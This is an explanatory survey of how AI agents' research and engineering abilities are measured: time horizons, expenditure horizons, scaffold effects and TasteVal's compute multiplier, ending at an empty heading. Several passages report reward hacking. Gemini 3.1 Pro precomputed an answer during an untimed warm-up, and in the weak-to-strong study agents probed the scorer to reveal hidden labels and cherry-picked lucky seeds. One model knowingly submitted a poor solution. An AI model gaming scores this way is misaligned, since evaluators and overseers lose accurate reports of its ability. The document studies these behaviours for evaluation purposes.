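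Estimates of task length are rough. In METR's March 2026 analysis, 80% of individual people's times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. People tend to overestimate in at least some other fields. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks, specialists who hadn't written the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70.

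This noise makes the strongest models look better than they are, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length somebody overestimated. One correction for it would cut those models' time horizons by around 30%, though the plausible range is from no cut to 60%.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them. Opus 4.6's horizon was almost 12 hours on the full set but about seven hours without the public tasks, mostly because it did so well on the RE-Bench projects. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench, so adding or removing a few of them can change its horizon by hours.

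Failures on very short tasks can also raise a model's measured horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve and push its halfway point further out. When the March analysis changed every failure under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

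The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis including the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, and including this information raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be distorted if METR's strongest contractors took the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

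The reliability level matters most when asking whether models have caught up with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with human reliability, so that a model's horizon is the task length at which it becomes less reliable than METR's contractors. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 444 billion minutes, the figure in the title of a later discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The horizon falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would have done about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks. The crossing point can move this far when the model and human reliability curves are nearly parallel, because a small shift in either curve then moves it a long way. The estimated date at which models reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026.

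Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A week is a large advance on the eight-hour contest in RE-Bench. But according to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer, so at least part of the week is probably estimated rather than measured.

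Companies' own records suggest that models are much less capable on everyday work than METR's results imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which infers METR horizons from another index of benchmark scores. Most of it is probably real, because work inside a company depends on context that METR's self-contained tasks leave out by design.

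### Where the money runs out

The time horizon also lacks a fixed budget. METR gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off, which worked well when this happened early, but the strongest models now keep improving as evaluators spend more on them. METR's comparison quotes a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, which limited agents to 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

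In July 2026, METR proposed an alternative called the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. The budget covers the agent's model fees, the computing time for its experiments and the people's wages, so evaluators can compare costs that hours don't measure.

Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of their time, while an agent finds easy improvements quickly and then gets stuck. The agent's figures here are invented.

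| Money spent | Speedup from the agent | Speedup from people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The two are equal at $3,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon. But a manager with $10,000 would do better to spend only $1,000 on the agent, which yields 0.9%, and the rest on people, for a total of about 4.5%. A second $1,000 spent on the agent would add only 0.2%, while people would deliver 0.4% for the same money. People would have charged $2,250 for the work the agent did for $1,000. METR calls the $1,250 difference the cost saving, and considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon, though harder to estimate.

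METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, using the six agents it had allowed to spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their improvements disappeared when METR reran them. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at $3,300. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concluded that agents working alone had so far had little effect on its progress.

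Even if an agent beats people at $1,000, running it again may add little. METR explains this with what it calls the apple-picking model, in which an agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, leaving few for a second run, while people can keep climbing the ladder. If this is right, an agent's lead depends on how much work other agents have already done on the problem. METR's horizons are therefore probably somewhat too short, since its runs started from a record that agents had helped to set.

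### Where the $2,500 comes from

The horizon is only as accurate as the estimate of what human work costs, and nobody had recorded how long speedrun contributors worked. METR interviewed two of the most prolific, who estimated that six of their records had taken them 142 hours. Those records made training 9.8% faster in total, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours. That gave about ten hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model's estimates for the six records were well below the contributors' own. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

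Reading code is a poor way to estimate research time. One contributor spent about 40 hours on a record, much of it on reading and experiments, and submitted a small change that the model estimated at about seven hours' work. Most of the contributors' time went into failed ideas that do not appear in the code.

The true cost of human progress is probably higher than METR's estimate of $2,500. The estimate leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and the time of people who tried but never set a record. It also leaves out 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and chatting. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records in the interviews took on average. Leaving out computing costs matters much less, since the same contributor spent about $3,000 on computing across all 18 records.

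METR recalculated the horizons to see how much this matters:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The two models also swap places in the top row. No run spent as much as $14,400, so that crossing is outside the range METR measured. METR argues that the comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. That seems right for large differences, such as the one between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, but not for small ones.

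The agents wasted a lot of money. Each had 32 graphics processors available at all times, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. A more economical set-up would improve the agents' results at small budgets, but it wouldn't raise their horizons much. Opus 4.8 never achieved a speedup above about 1.5%, which people could produce for about $3,750, so its horizon couldn't exceed $3,750 even if its computing time were free. The limit would be about $2,250 if it were based only on improvements that the speedrun's maintainer would accept.

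The method works best where progress is fairly steady, because occasional breakthroughs after months of effort make both curves much harder to estimate. The speedrun suits it unusually well, as each 1% improvement took people roughly the same effort while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Developers also shouldn't have trained their models on the problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on the speedrun.

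The method is also limited because it compares agents working alone with people working alone, when in practice people use agents. A person who delegates the easy improvements and keeps the difficult ones should do better than either, as in the example with $10,000 to spend. But METR cites an earlier study in which people did worse with AI help than without it. Measuring the effect of AI help properly would take an experiment that gives AI tools to some people and not to others, which METR says would be very informative but difficult to organise.

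### When the curves don't cross

An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. They did on RE-Bench in 2024 and on the speedrun in mid-2026, but on some tasks they no longer do. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, valued people's time at $119 an hour and graphics processors at $2.50 an hour. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than people for less money at every budget tested, so there was no expenditure horizon.

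Only one of METR's comparisons with human performance remains useful in that situation, the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's cost. If reaching a score costs people $6,000 and an agent $500, the ratio is 12. It may differ at other scores, and it can't be calculated for scores that no one in the study reached. For those scores, evaluators need stronger or better-funded experts, or measures that don't involve people, such as how much further the agent gets when its budget doubles.

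METR writes that if the crossing point disappeared across the work of a leading AI laboratory, with agents beating people at every budget, AI R&D would be automated by many definitions, including those in developers' safety policies. Four tasks are a long way from covering that work, and all of them have a score to optimise. They also show only that the agent won within the budgets the researchers tried, and most human baselines end after a day or two.

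## How scaffolding changes the result

Any comparison between agents and people also depends on the scaffold the evaluators gave the agent. On PaperBench, o1's score nearly doubled when the evaluators switched scaffolds, so the lower score alone would have understated what the model could do by almost half.

### The scaffold's work during a long run

A language model only produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions. Many papers call it a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures that run in a loop. C selects what the model sees, such as instructions, tool descriptions and the history of the run. U carries out the model's action and updates the state of the task. T checks whether the run is over. When the task is in state sₜ, the scaffold computes

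cₜ = C(sₜ), aₜ ∼ π(· | cₜ), (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ∼ U(sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the model, which reads the context cₜ and writes the action aₜ, and oₜ is the output that comes back. The loop repeats until T(sₜ) = 1. By this definition an agent is a model combined with a scaffold, so a score always measures the combination.

When an agent trains a small network, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the end of the log or an error message, and the model uses that output to write the next command. After a day of this, the history may be longer than the model can read at once. The scaffold then has to drop or summarise older steps, and the agent may lose track of which settings have already failed. Many scaffolds therefore have the agent keep notes, a to-do list or a log of its experiments.

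Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured how much this memory helps. Near the midpoint of a run, they erased the agent's conversation, notes and code comments but kept its half-finished solution. They compared its next version with the one it produced with its memory intact. Memory improved the next version for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 0.145 (LongCat-2.0) on a scale from 0 to 1. Weaker models generally gained more. In a few cases memory made the next version worse because the agent kept relying on a wrong early conclusion.

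Some scaffolds run several copies of the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the two scaffolds METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then executes the highest-rated one. Claude Code has a simple loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps.

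The scaffold may also have to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. METR added messages about remaining tokens to Claude Code and Codex for its tests. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 36 long engineering projects and shows that they manage time badly. The team read all 302 runs that scored zero in the main test. In these runs, GPT-5.4 often submitted after very little exploration, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro often used up its time without submitting anything.

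### PaperBench without the option to stop

Starace and colleagues tested a change to the stopping rule. Their simple scaffold, BasicAgent, gives the model a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, and lets it end the run at any time. IterativeAgent removes the option to stop early, so the agent has to use its full 12 hours. It also prompts the model to work in small steps.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
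|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Claude scored well above o1 on the simple scaffold and well below it on the iterative one, which removed the option to stop early. Claude had rarely stopped early on the simple scaffold, so it had less to gain from that change. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 again if they had changed only the stopping rule, but they didn't test this. Because the iterative scaffold changed the prompts and the stopping rule together, the scores don't show which change helped o1.

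Extra time helped much less, as o1's 36-hour run on the iterative scaffold reached only 26.0%.

### Long engineering projects in 2026

Two teams compared scaffolds on AutoLab's projects in 2026 and reached different conclusions. In each project, the agent gets a working program that performs poorly and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it.

Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the projects with three scaffolds: terminus-2, their default; pi-mono, a lightweight scaffold; and mini-swe-agent, which they had modified with a prompt telling the agent to keep optimising and not to submit its first working version. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 with pi-mono and 0.64 with the modified mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the four models with pi-mono, at 0.50. Compared with terminus-2, the modified mini-swe-agent raised the scores of the two weakest models by 0.13 and 0.20 but slightly lowered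 GPT-5.4's. Xu and colleagues think that a model that can't write a good solution in one pass can still reach one by trial and error if the scaffold keeps it working.

Part of this improvement came from spending more. An attempt by Kimi K2.6 cost $0.40 with pi-mono and $2.05 with the persistent scaffold.

Li and colleagues found much smaller effects with newer models. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on all 36 projects, three times per project, using Claude Code, the developer's own scaffold and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with any model. The best-of-three scores differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Average scores differed a little more. Compared with Claude Code, Kimi's own scaffold raised its average by 0.055, and Codex raised GPT-5.5's by 0.019. The models' ranking stayed the same throughout.

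The newer models may be less sensitive to scaffolding, but the choice of scaffolds probably explains more of the disagreement. Claude Code, Codex, Kimi's own scaffold and OpenCode all help an agent organise long jobs. Pi-mono and the modified mini-swe-agent differ in how long they keep a model working, and the main weakness of several models that Xu and colleagues tested was that they stopped too early. The difference between two successive versions of Kimi is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the spread from 0.43 to 0.055.

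More elaborate scaffolds aren't necessarily better. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 72 hours to complete a research project, from literature review to finished paper. GPT-5.5 in plain Codex scored 45.0 out of 100. Two scaffolds that added libraries of research skills to Codex scored 43.0 and 39.2. Two systems with their own research workflows scored 37.3 and 21.4, and the lower-scoring one broke down at the same stage in both of its runs, once because of a missing software import. The groups also received different instructions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Changing the model made a larger difference, as GPT-6 Astra scored 70.6 in plain Codex.

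### Have scaffold effects shrunk?

On coding tasks, the choice of scaffold has affected stronger models less than weaker ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for the same models on different scaffolds. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across three scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Those two models solved at least 95% of the tasks, which leaves a scaffold little room to help. The score of a weaker model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points, and it solved between 21 and 32 of the 51 hardest tasks depending on the scaffold.

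Costs have converged less across scaffolds than scores have. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. An expenditure horizon could therefore depend heavily on the scaffold even when the final scores do not.

Outside coding, scaffolds sometimes matter more for newer models. The team that runs CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can rerun a paper's released code, built a standard scaffold to compare models fairly. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, used Claude Code instead in December 2025. Correcting grading mistakes raised the score to 95%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51% on the standard scaffold and almost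 10 points lower with Claude Code, so Opus 4.5 looked like the weaker model on the standard scaffold alone. The team suggests that newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for older models may hinder stronger ones.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Jason Starace, 2026) tested the prediction, made in advance, that the strongest models' scores would vary least across three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. (Jason Starace is not the Giulio Starace who led the PaperBench team.) The opposite was true for Anthropic's models, and Opus 4.7's scores varied by up to 28 points on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate because it excludes runs affected by a software fault. It falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also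 had different tools.

METR found that the scaffold had almost no effect on the time horizon of Opus 4.5, the same model that had improved so much on CORE-Bench. It tested the model with Claude Code and with ReAct, then resampled the data many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. In an early test on *PostTrainBench*, the effect depended on the model. *PostTrainBench* reports that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 20.2% in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, about what the models it had to train scored before any training. Opus 4.5 scored 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode. The OpenCode results came from single runs, so they are less certain.

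The effect of a scaffold therefore depends on how well it suits the model and task, and better models don't reliably remove it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, among models of similar ability, the scaffold accounts for at least as much of the variation on long tasks as the model does. The results from Xu and colleagues give this some support. Those from Li and colleagues count against it, since their seven models differed by up to 0.237 on the same scaffold, about four times the largest change from switching scaffolds.

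### Why a low score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. A model's average score depends on its scaffold, and the best it could do is the highest average it would reach with any possible scaffold. Evaluators try only a few scaffolds, so that best average is at least as high as any they measure. A low score shows that the model failed with the scaffold it was given, and a better scaffold might raise the score. Starace and colleagues accordingly call their PaperBench results an initial baseline rather than the limit of what the models could do.

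A low score is weak evidence of a model's limits if the evaluators ran only one default scaffold. But if skilled engineers have spent weeks on different scaffolds and the score has stopped rising, the model probably can't do much better with current methods. According to Jason Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper and put less effort into the others.

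The lower-bound argument assumes that the score isn't inflated, but chance, a lenient judge, a memorised solution or reward hacking can push it above what the model can really do. Li and colleagues had agents write down lessons from one project and use them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a reward hack as a general lesson. On a project to speed up a standard cryptographic calculation, it computed the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62 although the calculation was no faster.

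### Expertise built into the scaffold

Testing a model with increasingly helpful scaffolds can overstate its ability. Almost any model would get a perfect score with a scaffold that contained the solution, and many real scaffolds contain part of the solution.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, built a scaffold from the working habits of people who train language models. It prescribes the training software and requires the agent to do a small trial run before a full one, check its data against the format of the test, and log every experiment. On PostTrainBench, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score in Codex from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score in OpenCode from 12.1% to 19.6%. The gain for GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret because *TrainExplorer* gives a baseline of 19.0% for the same model in Codex, and the 4.2-point difference between the two baselines is larger than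 the 3.7-point gain.

The benefit also depends on using the full scaffold. On one of the base models, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% without the scaffold and 32.6% with it. When Yu and colleagues removed only the part that handles training, the score fell to 20.2%, lower than with no scaffold.

TrainExplorer gives its agents a library compiled from more than 300 papers on training language models, covering seven domains that match the seven tests in PostTrainBench. A planning agent picks promising strategies from the library, and other agents then change one component at a time to see its effect. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code and 39.0% in TrainExplorer, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex (36.2%). On one base model, removing the planning stage and its library cut the score from 37.8% to 32.5%.

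GLM-5.2's result with the library doesn't show that it is a better researcher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never had it. People had already picked out the papers relevant to these tests, and choosing what to read is part of a researcher's job. Using published papers isn't unfair in itself, since human experts read them too.

Evaluators can test how widely a scaffold helps by trying it on new tasks. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise Claude Code's instructions over four rounds, based on how LongCat-2.0 behaved on three of the engineering projects. The new instructions told the agent to work out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to restore its best version before finishing. They raised LongCat-2.0's average score by 0.12 on those three projects and by 0.06 on others of the same type. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on that type of project. Scores on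 unrelated projects did not clearly improve. The instruction to work out what the scoring program rewards would also be of little use in research where no program computes a score.

Whether to count the expertise built into a scaffold depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An AI company estimating how much of its own research it could automate should count it, because its engineers would build similar scaffolds. Someone asking whether a model's judgement exceeds an expert's should exclude it, because experts made some of the decisions when they built the scaffold.

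### Tokens, computing power and tools

Resource limits affect results just as prompts and subagents do, so evaluators should treat them as part of the scaffold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its token cap and simple scaffold both lower its measured results on hacking tasks.

Time and token limits don't affect every model equally. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reasoned for so long between steps that it took fewer than ten actions before the deadline in 9 of its 12 attempts at GPU programming. A longer deadline would probably have helped it more than it would have helped a faster model. Evaluators can check whether a limit matters by raising it. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens it had allowed Opus 4.5, so it tried 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

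Access to tools also affects results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* switches off web access in Claude Code and Codex, which prevents agents from looking up answers but also removes a tool programmers normally use. Its scores measure how models perform without the web and with at most 50 minutes per task.

### What evaluators do about it

Many evaluators use the same scaffold for every model, which makes the set-up equal but can favour the models that suit it. The CORE-Bench team now plans to look for scaffolds that work well with particular models. Trying several scaffolds per model and keeping the best score gives a higher lower bound on capability, but it multiplies the cost. The highest of several noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck, as with best-of-k.

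Evaluators can also use the scaffold that the model's developer built. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs most Claude and GPT models this way and reports each score for a combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. These scores describe what a customer would get. But if the developer trained the model on its own scaffold, evaluators can't separate the model's general ability from its familiarity with one set of tools. Developers also design these scaffolds mainly for people who check in as the agent works. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex unattended, the model ended many runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

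Evaluators can also state how much elicitation they did, so that readers can judge how much a score might rise with more. They may have to rely on the developer for some of this information. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR drew partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities, which outsiders can't easily check.

Evaluators can give every model the same helper agent to write the code and vary only the model that directs it. Falck and colleagues did this when they paired Faraday with Codex, and TasteVal also separates the researcher from the coder. This isolates the ability to direct research better than a score for the whole job does. The result still depends on the helper, because a strong one may fill in sensible details the director left out and a weak one may ruin a good plan.

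## What a score above the expert baseline shows

A score above the expert baseline can mean three things. An agent has an efficiency lead if it matches the experts' result sooner or for less money. It has a quality lead if it gets a better result than the experts on the same budget. It has set a record if it gets a result that no expert team has reached on any budget.

These claims need different evidence. RE-Bench agents had a large lead after two hours, but experts with more time overtook them, so the early lead didn't show who would get further. To establish a quality lead, an evaluator has to give both sides the same budget, and the result holds only for that budget. To establish a record, the evaluator has to know how well people have done with as much time and money as they wanted, which a baseline that ends after a few days can't show.

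Records can also be small. A human contributor might have matched the agents' 2% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track the following week.

METR (2026) notes that newer models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. An efficiency lead measured as a ratio of costs at one easier score doesn't capture this progress.

### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

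*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to measure an AI's lead over experts. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only the other two skills.

The test has eight tasks, all new and unpublished, on subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn describe a similar task that they did not use. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion in Mandarin to 12 million in Zulu, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss on clean text, with every language counting equally. The participant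 has to decide how much junk to filter out, how to divide the tokens between languages, and how many times to repeat the Zulu text.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and never writes experiment code. A separate agent, the Coder, carries out the experiments and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run. One monitor rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another removes any advice from the Coder's reports. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but the final result comes from a hidden test set. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

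This division of labour could have made a model look less capable than it was. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it did about as well as before.

The human baseline is stronger than in most benchmarks. The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They directed the same Coder on the same budgets as the models, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts tried each task, and the baseline uses only the best attempt on each. A model's result is an average over six runs, so its typical performance is compared with the best of about three people.

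### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours, and a model passes 1 after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model gets as much from an hour of experiments as the expert gets from two. It would reach the expert's score in half the time on the same hardware, but not necessarily in the same time on half the hardware.

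Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If the model does worse and ends at 0.8, they find when the expert first passed 0.8. If that took the expert 10 hours and the model used all 40 of its hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

If the model does better than the expert, the two are compared at the expert's final score, and the model's later gains don't count. A model that passes 1 after 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2 whether it ends at 1.1 or at 3. To keep the measure from flattening out, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 instead of the experts, then convert the result into human units. If a model needs half as much computing as the Opus 5 reference, which is worth 1.5 experts, its multiplier is 3.

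This conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5 and the experts is the same at every score. The experts had at most 40 hours, so the multiplier for a model that scores well above their best result is partly an extrapolation. Comparing every model directly with the experts gives almost the same growth rate.

| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
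| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

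A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and 1 matches the best expert's result. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, so their scores cover seven. Of the models in the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has intervals entirely above 1. Its lead over the best expert is clear on efficiency but small on quality, where the lower end of the interval is only just above 1.

Opus 5.5's cost advantage is much larger. Its runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123. Wages account for nearly all of the difference, because 40 hours on one H100 cost only about $100 at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used. In a laboratory where a single experiment costs $100,000, halving the number of experiments would matter far more than saving $9,000 in wages.

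### Why efficiency grows faster than the final score

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

A small improvement in the final score corresponds to a large saving in time, mainly because each further hour of experiments adds less than the one before. Suppose that, near the expert's level, doubling the computing time adds 0.12 to the score. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the expert would then end where the expert would have ended with 2.3 times as many hours. Its score would be 1 + 0.12 × log₂(2.3), or 1.14, which is what Opus 5.5 got. On the same assumption, a model would need more than eight doublings of efficiency to score 2.

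The table shows the same flattening. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold but the score only 1.6-fold.

The two growth rates also cover different periods. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when it changed sharply. They found no significant change in the trend of final scores, so the 14.6-month figure covers the whole period since 2023.

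The compute multiplier matters more to a company short of computing power, because a higher multiplier is like having more computing power for experiments. The final score is a better measure of whether models can find what experts can't, and by that measure the models' advantage is small and growing slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 official submissions against the published literature for original ideas, and it found none with a new component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% tuning a known recipe, 72% combining several and 8% modifying one. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish models from people on this test. It may only show that 40 GPU-hours is too little for a new idea to improve the score.

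The average scores don't show some of the models' weaknesses. The strongest experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it often put several training runs into one experiment, which made it slower to abandon a bad idea.

TasteVal can't show that a model has set a record. The tasks are private and new, so only the 24 experts have seriously attempted them, and each stopped at 40 GPU-hours.

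### Nine agents against two researchers

Anthropic has run two comparisons on AI safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, having learned only from the teacher's often mistaken labels. Wen and colleagues measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

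PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and got 0.97 for about $18,000. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method with a PGR of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time. The accuracies in this example are invented.

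The two budgets may have been close in dollar terms. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. On that rough estimate, the agents achieved a PGR four times as high for similar spending.

But the human baseline was weak, since the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent their own. The agents also had the researchers' code from the beginning, and Anthropic plots their progress starting from the human result. People had given each agent a different direction to explore, and without these directions the agents soon converged on a few approaches and did worse.

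The 0.97 is also probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. Some changed a single answer to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

The best test of such a method is to use it elsewhere. With some retuning, the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Anthropic's own training system with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the signal they got from the large model was too weak, and that a better way of questioning it might have worked.

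The result shows that agents can take a well-defined problem much further than two specialists did in a week of tuning. It isn't a record in any strong sense, because Wen and colleagues assembled the test themselves and it has no history of human attempts beyond that week.

### Repeated attempts against one-shot ideas

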